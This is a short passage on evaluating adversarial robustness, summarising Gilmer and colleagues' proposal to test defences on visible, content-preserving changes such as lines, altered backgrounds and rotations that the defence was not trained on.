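To assess security, Gilmer and colleagues recommend adding tests with visible changes that leave the content intact, such as lines, altered backgrounds and rotations. Researchers would train a defence on some kinds of change and test it on others. A defence that resisted only the changes it was trained on would then do badly, even if it scored well under a norm limit.
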